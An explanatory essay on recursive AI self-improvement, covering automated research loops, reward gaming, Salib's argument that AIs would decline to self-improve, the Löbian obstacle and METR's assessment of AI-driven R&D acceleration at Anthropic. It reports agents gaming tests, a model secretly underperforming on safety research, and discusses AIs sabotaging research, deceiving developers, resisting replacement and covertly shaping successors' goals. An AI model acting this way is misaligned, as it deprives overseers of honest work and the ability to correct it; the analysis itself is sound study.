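AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. Language models then write modified versions, the evaluator runs them, and the system adds the best correct ones to a database from which the models draw their next starting points.

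Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the main operation in a neural network. This made one important kernel (a small program that runs a single operation on a chip) 23 per cent faster and cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1 per cent. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If that saved 1 per cent overall, the kernel accounted for roughly 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about that much.

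Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the system sped up the training of its own successors. A 1 per cent saving makes the same model slightly cheaper to train, but no better at proposing changes. To get a model that proposes better changes, the company would have to put the saving into more training or experiments.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a much smaller version of the loop, called autoresearch. An AI agent could edit the 630 lines of code that trained a small language model. It ran about twelve short training experiments an hour and checked how well each model predicted text it had not seen. The agent kept a change if the predictions improved and otherwise restored the old code. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

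Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2 fell by 11 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

Critics replied that AI companies had automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code, look things up online and learn from its earlier experiments. He has a point about step 2, where better proposals save many tests. But the agent was working on a smaller and simpler model than itself, and except for what it had recorded, it was no better at research after the 700th experiment than before the first.

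### Did the improver get better?

A rising score doesn't show that a system has become better at improving systems. Suppose any improver can add 0.1 points to system A and 0.8 points to system B, perhaps because B has an obvious flaw. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one will seem eight times as good even if the two are equally able. A better improver may also seem worse because it starts from a system that is already close to its limit.

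To test whether an improver has itself improved, researchers can give the earlier and later versions identical copies of the same system and the same budget, then compare the results. Of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only 4 of those made this comparison. The later improver did better in three of the four. In one of these, which tested a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

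The fourth, STOP, was an earlier system in which a program for improving other programs worked on itself. The new version was better when it ran on GPT-4, but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or another model, Mixtral.

Srikanth and colleagues made a similar comparison with AIDE². In their main run, the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next rewrite but never proposed one itself. They then did six more runs from a shared starting point, with an improved version proposing the rewrites in three and the engineers' agent proposing them in the other three. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the improved version and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. They called the result inconclusive and said a clearer answer would cost too much.

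| System | What the loop improved | Did the improved system propose the next changes? | Evidence of a better improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including training code | Only through later Gemini models | None reported |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | No | None reported |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own coding harness | Yes | Gains lasted longer than with a fixed proposer |
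| Hyperagents | Its own harness, including the proposer | Yes | The evolved proposer also worked in a new field |
| AIDE² | A research agent's harness | Not in the main run | Inconclusive |
| STOP | A program that improves programs | Yes | Yes with GPT-4, no with two other models |
| MetaRSI | Its own improvement procedure | Yes | 7.2 points against 4.9 |

The evidence for the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that letting the proposer change was worthwhile. It doesn't suggest that a late proposer would beat an early one if both started with the same agent, because the two runs soon had different agents to work on.

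Hyperagents tested agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics by having them build agents to grade mathematics solutions, without letting them change their own proposers. The evolved agents did much better than the original agent, which made little or no progress in 50 rounds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count this as a strict comparison, because the evolved agents kept their task-solving code as well as their proposers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that, in a further test, nearly all of the benefit came from the proposer.

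A few of these loops have been fully recursive, meaning that the improved system was measurably better at making further improvements. The strict comparisons cover only one or a few steps, and in STOP and Hyperagents the underlying language model stayed frozen. None of the comparisons shows the advantage growing from round to round, which an intelligence explosion would require. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their own results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

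### What limits these loops

A loop can only select for what its score measures, and part of any score is luck. Suppose that none of the proposals is really an improvement and that every score contains some random error. The second version still has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of being the best so far, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use this to work out how many of 99 useless proposals a loop would accept on average:

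1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The three AIDE² runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. Luck alone would have produced slightly fewer than the formula's 4.2, because some proposals were too faulty to score and errors in real tests are not as independent as the formula assumes. Even so, a series of accepted changes is almost no evidence of progress. The good evidence for AIDE² is its results on benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites.

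The system can also learn to satisfy the score without doing the task. In one robotics experiment, a program used an imaginary sphere around a target to check whether the robot had reached it. The agent learned to stop exactly on the surface of the sphere. Its changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the task. In a self-play experiment where a model judged its own answers, the share it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent while the share that was correct stayed at 20 per cent. Using a different judge did not solve the problem, because models from other companies accepted many of the same mistakes.

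Chen, Wang and Qu rank the available signals by how hard they are to fool:

1. Proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs.
2. Running the code and seeing whether it passes its tests.
3. Other models trained or instructed to act as judges.
4. The model's own confidence in its answer.

They find that self-improvement has worked best near the top of this list, although they call this a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. The pattern fits the cases above, since AlphaEvolve and autoresearch both had scores that a computer could calculate. But self-improvement can fail even with a sound score. In one study of training on code, where tests checked whether each program worked, the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

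Training on a model's own output can also cause model collapse, in which rare material disappears over many generations and the output becomes more uniform. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model writes a thousand documents to train its successor. Even if each new document has the correct one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning the disease, the chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. In that case the successor's training data contains nothing about the disease, so the documents it writes for the next model will not cover it either. Self-play can narrow in a similar way when the Challenger keeps producing the few kinds of problem that reliably earn it a reward.

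Developers can largely prevent this by mixing in human-written text or other outside information. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that a completely closed loop does degrade, but that nobody needs to run one. Researchers don't yet know how much outside information is needed.

Gains on one set of tasks may also fail to carry over to others. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, went from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution, but gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two coding tests that it had not used. A rival method tested alongside it lost 3.4 points on one of those tests. Changes found through cheap experiments on small models may also not help the largest models, on which experiments are expensive. Karpathy's 20 changes worked on a somewhat larger model, but finding out whether such changes help a model thousands of times larger requires tests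 at or near that size.

Almost all of this work is what Chen, Wang and Qu call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external score. The improvement eventually levels off, because once a system does as well as the score can measure, the process has no way to select a better version. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the process that improves it or the standard that defines "better". The system in Hyperagents changes part of that process but keeps the standard.

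A system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its own graders along with the agents they grade. When the panel of judges included its own grader, its proof-writing agent outscored one designed by people. Without that grader, the two were about equal, at 4.03 and 4.08. A system that sets its own standard can make progress that doesn't show up under other standards.

Chen, Wang and Qu suggest that mature self-improving systems may accumulate tested methods while the underlying model's ability grows much more slowly. This is a fair description of the harness experiments, but it is less convincing for loops that produce new weights, because these can improve the model itself and so start the next round with a more capable one.

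Loops of this kind neither need nor supply an explanation of why a change works. Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which parts of their final agent make it better. One of its rules was supposed to stop it from picking solutions that had scored well by luck, but when they replayed the agent's decisions, they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

Accepted changes can also affect behaviour that nobody was scoring. The same researchers had their agents write faster kernels, then checked whether the kernels were also faster in real training code. The share of cases in which an agent had gamed the speed test fell from 55 to 32 per cent over the run. The loop did not select against gaming, so it would have accepted the same rewrites if that share had risen.

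## Would an AI build a successor whose goals it cannot check?

Changes in behaviour that nobody scored matter little to a system with no stake in the result. But they could matter to an AI running the loop if it is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about some state of the world. Such an AI may know how to train a stronger successor but be unable to tell what the successor will pursue, because a network's goals, like its skills, are in weights that nobody can read. People have the same difficulty when they build AI. Researchers call it the alignment problem: making sure that an AI pursues the goals its maker intends.

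### Salib's argument

Most accounts of runaway AI assume that a capable, goal-directed AI would improve itself as soon as it could, because more capability helps with almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, defends three claims:

1. An AI that could improve itself would have reason not to, because the improved system might have different goals and the power to act on them.
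2. The AIs that reach this point would probably recognise the danger before they could remove it.
3. If such AIs preferred not to improve, they could act together to prevent it.

Salib concludes that self-improvement is somewhat unlikely even once it becomes possible. He writes of what AIs "fear" and "want", but says readers can take these words as metaphors. His argument requires only that AIs act as if they had such states.

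His reasons for thinking that an AI should avoid self-improvement come from the usual argument that people should worry about AI: any level of capability can go with any goal, most goals give an agent reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, and alignment is hard. None of these premises depends on who builds the AI, so if they give people a reason to worry about making a smarter AI, they give an AI the same reason.

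Salib argues that even if an AI can copy its own goal into its successor, an advantage it would have over people, the two could still come into conflict. In a version of the well-known paper-clip factory thought experiment, training rewards an AI, AI1, for each paper clip it makes. AI1 then trains a stronger system, AI2, using a copy of the same reward rule. But the copied rule rewards AI2 for the clips that AI2 makes, so the two systems compete for steel.

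AI1 could avoid this by tying both systems to the same score, but that fails if AI1 never learned to care about the score. Perhaps training rewarded it so often for bending wire that it came to value bending. AI2 might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting instead. AI2 would then score higher by making more clips, but its switch away from bending would be a disaster for AI1's own goal.

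Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have seen it in real systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI in a simple game earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers put the AI in a game with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

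AI1 can copy the reward rule, which is a short piece of code, but not the goal it learned. To give AI2 that goal deliberately, AI1 would first have to find it in its own weights.

### Which ability comes first?

Salib argues that whether an AI would see the danger in time depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved system with its own goals.

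| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Starts improving, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without stopping | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it solves alignment | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
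| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the order "recognise, improve, align" is by far the most likely. To recognise the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it has to know all this and also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goals than with the right ones. Likewise, most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

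He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to AIs. People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment before AI surpasses them.

He also argues that the most dangerous orderings are likely only in worlds that are fairly safe for other reasons. Alignment would usually come before self-improvement only if it were the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so in such a world they would soon solve alignment too. This assumes that alignment is about as hard for people as for AIs, which may be wrong. An AI can start from a copy of itself, which already has its goals, while people have no such starting point. An AI might therefore learn to preserve its own goals before people can reliably give it theirs.

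Part of the ranking has held up. GPT-4 could explain the risk argument, and apply it to an AI that builds AI, well before models could do much AI research. But models have not clearly shown the reluctance that Salib expected. Gemini and Claude models have already worked on making AI training faster. People assigned them those tasks, however, so this is only weak evidence of what an AI would do if it could choose for itself.

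Salib grants that catastrophe doesn't require self-improvement. People could build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI, and an AI that never improved itself could still hack, deceive people or control weapons. He thinks the harm from systems short of superintelligence could be on the scale of a pandemic or nuclear war.

### Improving only by proof

An AI could avoid the gamble by demanding proof before each change, like the original Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the machine an initial program with one part that deals with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, the cost of each computation and whatever its designers know about the environment. A utility function defines success, typically as:

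utility = expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life

The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that:

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of leaving the code as it is

When the machine finds such a pair, it switches to the new program, which can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone also means continuing to search, so the right-hand side accounts for better rewrites the machine might find later. If switching now would add 10 units of reward and waiting for a better rewrite would add 15, the inequality is false and the machine waits.

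The machine uses its existing utility function to evaluate every rewrite. A program with a different goal could pass only if running it served the old goal better, which is the assurance that AI1 lacks in Salib's example. But the machine can't adopt any improvement that it can't prove is useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges that some useful rewrites have no proof from the machine's axioms, and that a real machine would lack the time or memory to find many other proofs. The problem is worse for neural networks, because nobody knows how to prove much about how a network with a trillion weights will behave in the open world.

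Modern systems named after the Gödel machine therefore use tests. Schmidhuber himself worked on one of them, and *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, presents it as only an approximation of the optimal machine.

Testing has limits that better tests cannot remove. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, studied automatic gates, programs that decide whether to accept a proposed update. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and an update is an improvement if it outputs 1. Someone who knows how the gate works can submit a candidate that does the following:

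- Run the gate on this candidate.
- If the gate accepts, output 0.
- If the gate rejects, output 1.

The gate is wrong either way, because the candidate is no better if accepted and a real improvement if rejected. So no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that makes random choices also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

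This is less alarming than it sounds, because a gate can still be safe if it rejects some good updates, as the Gödel machine does, and most updates are not designed to defeat their gate. Another result from Moser and colleagues matters more for goals. In practice, a gate tests each candidate for a limited time and can reliably find updates that raise the test score. But they construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score.

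Suppose the tests last an hour, and each new version does slightly better in the first hour but slightly worse over the following month. Each version would test better than the last, yet the tenth could be much worse than the first. An AI's goals could drift across generations in the same way if the tests did not measure them. The result is a mathematical construction, so it shows that such drift is possible, but not how common it would be.

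### The Löbian obstacle

Even an AI that could prove a lot would have trouble with a successor that does its own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it would pass on its design unchanged, like identical tiles repeating across a floor.

Imagine an AI called A that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that includes arithmetic. A is considering whether to build B, a more capable AI that would follow the same rule and use the same theory. A cannot check B's actions one at a time in advance, because the point of building B is that B will find actions that A would never have thought of. So A needs a general argument:

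1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action that B takes will be safe.

This looks trivial, since A already relies on T for its own actions. But A has to prove the conclusion in T, and for that it has to prove step 2 in T. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out for any useful theory. For any statement P:

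If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

T can prove that its proofs of P are trustworthy only when it can already prove P. If A could prove step 2 for every possible action, T would prove that every action is safe, including setting fire to the building, so its safety proofs would be worthless.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then P is true". Any theory with enough arithmetic can express such a sentence.

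1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. From these two facts T can derive P. So if T proves L, then T proves P.
2. T is strong enough to reproduce this reasoning, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Joining this to the previous line gives "if T proves L, then P is true", which is L itself.
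4. So T proves L and therefore, by the reasoning in step 1, T proves P.

T may never lead to a false conclusion, but A cannot prove that within T. The same problem arises if B is an edited version of A, or even A itself tomorrow. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that A can approve one of B's judgements after seeing the proof, but before switching B on, A has to approve every judgement that B might ever make.

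One partial way around the obstacle is for A to use a stronger theory than B's theory T, consisting of T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. A could then prove that B is safe, but B's own successor would need a still weaker theory, and so on. An AI that started with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the theory below it proves is true, could approve ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

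The paper on paradoxes of rational agency proposes another way, in which B only sends proofs to A. A checks each one and takes all the actions itself, so it never has to trust B's reasoning as a whole. The drawback is that the system can act only on proofs that A, the weaker AI, has time to check.

Another option is to change the logic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle.

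Probability may be the most promising route, since real agents are rarely certain of anything. The researcher Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It sketches proofs that certain agents, which take whichever action they would have wanted to commit to in advance, would never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

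The proofs need strong assumptions. The agent's success must depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. In the most realistic version, a self-modification can change only one other choice, and the agent must estimate the value of its best choice as accurately as if it already knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Even if an agent has no reason to alter itself, it still lacks a reason to trust a much more capable successor.

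Trusting without any such reason can also go wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it trusts its future self to do it. If the task is to press a button once, on any day, the agent can reason each morning that tomorrow's version of itself will press it, and so never press it.

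The Löbian obstacle applies to an AI that insists on proof, and today's language models don't. An AI that accepted some risk could build a successor without proving anything about it, but the risk would accumulate. If each generation independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the original goals would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred generations. At 99.9 per cent, the chance would be about 90 per cent. An AI that cared about the distant future would therefore have good reason to be demanding at every step, and Salib is right that it would prefer to wait, if it could.

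### Can the AI afford to wait?

AI companies now decide whether to build the next model. In *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, Salib himself points out that the leading companies are deliberately building models to be good at AI research. If a model openly declines to help, the company can retrain it, use another model, or have people do the work. So the model's preferences would affect the outcome mainly if it could withhold effort without being noticed.

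In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. This is evidence that a model can secretly hold back, but it fits Salib's prediction poorly, because he expects AIs to resist work that makes AI more capable, not safety research.

Salib suggests that AIs might go further and stop people from building stronger systems. They could corrupt research data, add bugs to code, damage hardware or produce false results that lead researchers into dead ends. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from itself, but it would require AIs that could deceive their developers over a long period, which is worrying in itself.

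An AI that holds off on building a successor may lose to a competitor that doesn't, just as companies say they cannot pause while their rivals continue. Salib replies that AIs may cooperate better than people. Two AIs could show each other their code, and exact copies could predict each other's choices. Only a few AIs might be capable of self-improvement at first, and a small group can agree more easily.

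Showing code is less helpful than it sounds if the AIs are neural networks, because their plans are in the weights. Salib acknowledges that reading them there could be a hard interpretability problem, and his argument that an AI cannot safely pass on its goals relies on that problem remaining unsolved. He also accepts that people might keep building capable AIs until there were too many to coordinate.

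Salib gives another reason for AIs to obstruct progress, which is that companies tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. But this could also be a reason to take the risk of building a successor. Suppose an AI expects its developer to replace it within a year, with a 10 per cent chance that the replacement shares its goals. Helping to build the replacement could raise that chance to 50 per cent. Those odds are terrible compared with waiting safely, but the AI expects to be replaced whether or not it helps.

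### Copies and small changes

Much of Salib's argument concerns a newly trained successor, and critics have asked whether an AI could become more capable with less risk to its goals. Salib considers an AI that makes millions of copies of itself. If its goal is to personally bend as much metal as possible, each copy will want to do the bending itself, and the copies will compete. He thinks such self-centred goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system only for its own actions. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intends, as companies and governments do.

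When Salib posted a shorter version of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, readers made further suggestions. An AI could delete each copy after a short task and forbid copies of copies, so that none would have time to drift far. It could start with changes that seem safe, such as faster processors, more memory or a built-in search engine, and use the added ability to check riskier changes. Or it could change itself gradually and keep backups.

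Salib agreed that some changes are less risky, but he expected them to produce smaller gains than more aggressive ones. He was sceptical about backups, because an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals rather than restore the old version. That is a good objection if the changed AI decides whether to restore the backup. But the original could stay in control and run the new version as an adviser, much as A does when it lets B think but not act.

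Safer changes can bring substantial gains, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting only its harness. An AI with a strong wish to preserve its goals could therefore improve for a while without training any model, though new models have so far brought larger gains than new harnesses.

If an AI does train a successor, the successor may inherit some of its goals. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers and used it to train another copy of the same model, which had not been given the instruction. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. In another experiment, a model that had learned to give harmful answers passed on some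 of that tendency through numbers alone.

The effect usually did not appear when the two models came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. If two networks start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small training step towards imitating the other's output also moves one network's weights towards the other's, whatever the output is about.

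This weakens Salib's argument when a company makes the successor by further training an existing model, because the successor may inherit traits that nobody tried to pass on. It weakens the argument much less when the successor has a new architecture or newly initialised weights. A taste for owls is also much simpler than a goal that guides behaviour over months. Traits can disappear too, as rare material does in model collapse. If a model's goals show only in rare situations, a successor trained on its output might behave like its predecessor in ordinary use but differ in those situations, where it matters most.

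### An AI that does not care, or solves alignment first

An AI has a reason to avoid building a successor with different goals only if it cares what happens after its current task. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI, reports that Everitt and colleagues found in 2016 that self-modification is harmless if an agent judges futures by its current utility function. An agent that judges each future by the utility function it would have then may give itself goals that are easier to satisfy. One that fails to consider how self-modification will change its behaviour may lose its goals because it is indifferent to the change.

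Salib's argument is about AIs that protect their goals. A present-day model that trains another model may do the job as it would any other programming task, without considering the distant future. Salib accepts that people might use narrow AI with no awareness of its own goals to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. But he does not count it as self-improvement, because his paper answers the classic argument about AIs that pursue their own goals. His argument therefore applies least to the kind of automated research that people can most clearly run already.

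At the other extreme, an AI might care a great deal about its successors' goals and solve alignment. This would end the pause that Salib predicts, and the successors would have the AI's goals, whether or not people shared them. He says in the interview that an AI slightly more capable than people might solve the problem faster than they do, and that there are "no guarantees". An incomplete solution might be enough if it were reliable enough to beat the alternative, which may be a successor that someone else designs.

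### Declining or shaping

An AI that wants its goals to survive could still build a successor and try to make it share those goals. It might write training examples that favour them, design rewards that encourage them, or discard candidates that seem to have different goals. None of this requires reading the successor's weights. Trial and error can select for goals as it does for skills, but the successor may learn only to give the answers its maker is looking for.

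If an AI declines to build a successor, its developers get less help and may have to slow down. If it instead shapes the successor's goals, they get the progress they asked for along with goals they did not choose, and the corrupted successor may build others. Yet both responses serve to protect the AI's existing goals. Declining makes sense for an AI that can prevent anyone from building the successor. Shaping makes more sense if the successor will be built anyway, as it will be while companies are determined to train their next models. Salib's premises therefore support worrying about shaping at least as much as they support his prediction of a pause.

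Shaping would also be harder to notice than an open refusal. Developers could give several models the same instructions for building a successor and check whether each successor resembles its builder in ways the instructions don't explain. But the owl experiment shows that such a resemblance can arise without any attempt to produce it. To distinguish deliberate shaping from unintended resemblance, developers would have to include builders that don't share a base model with the successor, and read what those builders put into the training data.

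## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

How soon an AI could shape its successors depends partly on how much AI already helps build them. AI does a great deal of this work at the leading companies, but published estimates of the speedup range from less than 2 times to more than 50 times because they measure different things. Some count the code AI writes or the tasks it completes, while others estimate how much more a researcher gets done with its help. None of these figures measures how fast models improve, which matters most for recursive self-improvement and is the hardest to measure.

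### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic gave a small METR team access to internal data for eleven weeks ending in late October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of training compute, staffing, AI use and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. The team had to request records one at a time and did not try the unreleased models itself.

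METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean account of the assessment, reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then. METR calls the ratio between the two rates the acceleration and estimates it at 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

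An acceleration of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress as two years used to. If a quantity grows by a constant factor each year, this squares that factor, so something that used to triple every year would now grow ninefold.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and results that a program or another model can grade. METR was less sure that progress on messier work had sped up as much.

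The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, which is outside the interval. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

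The result still surprised people who had followed the question closely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring more people. METR therefore distinguishes three growth rates: the past rate, the present rate, and the rate the company would have today if it could not use AI. Nobody can observe the third, so METR had to estimate it.

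Park repeats an example with invented numbers. Suppose a capability used to double every year, now grows ninefold, and would triple without AI. Then:

- acceleration since the past = log 9 / log 2 ≈ 3.2
- acceleration due to AI = log 9 / log 3 = 2

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. The index now rises by about 29 points a year, 14 more than it used to, and 80 per cent of that increase is about 11 points. METR's central figures therefore imply that the index would rise by about 18 points a year without AI, and that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6 (29/18), which is less than the headline doubling.

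Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. The researchers thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI becoming the main cause later. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

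The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong. Anthropic's models may have started improving faster in late 2025 because of the same kind of training that gave OpenAI's models a similar boost a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024.

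This is compatible with the public data and with METR's view that AI was not the only important cause in late 2025. But the 1.9 estimate assumes a roughly constant pace after October 2025, so if AI now accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, the original boost must have faded during 2026 while AI's contribution grew by about as much. This is possible, but it would be something of a coincidence, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it.

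People also disagree about the shape of the change. Claude Mythos, a more capable line of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026, scored well above its predecessors, so the data might show one large jump and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks this was a defensible reading of the public models but that the scores of the unreleased ones rule it out. LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump combined with a slope about 1.6 times the old one also fits well. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. Most of these alternatives still include a real acceleration, but a smaller or more recent one.

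### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could publish its main conclusions and identify where redactions affected them, but readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR thinks they should.

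There are reasons to trust METR's analysis. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free tokens for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access, which gives it some incentive to be gentle.

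The team also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

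The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), crossing the threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation be a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

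### Anthropic's figures for code and experiments

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before early 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

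When code takes less effort to write, people also choose to do different work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents it as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of work.

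Anthropic's best-known figure comes from an exercise in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, which is much less if engineers have already tuned it.

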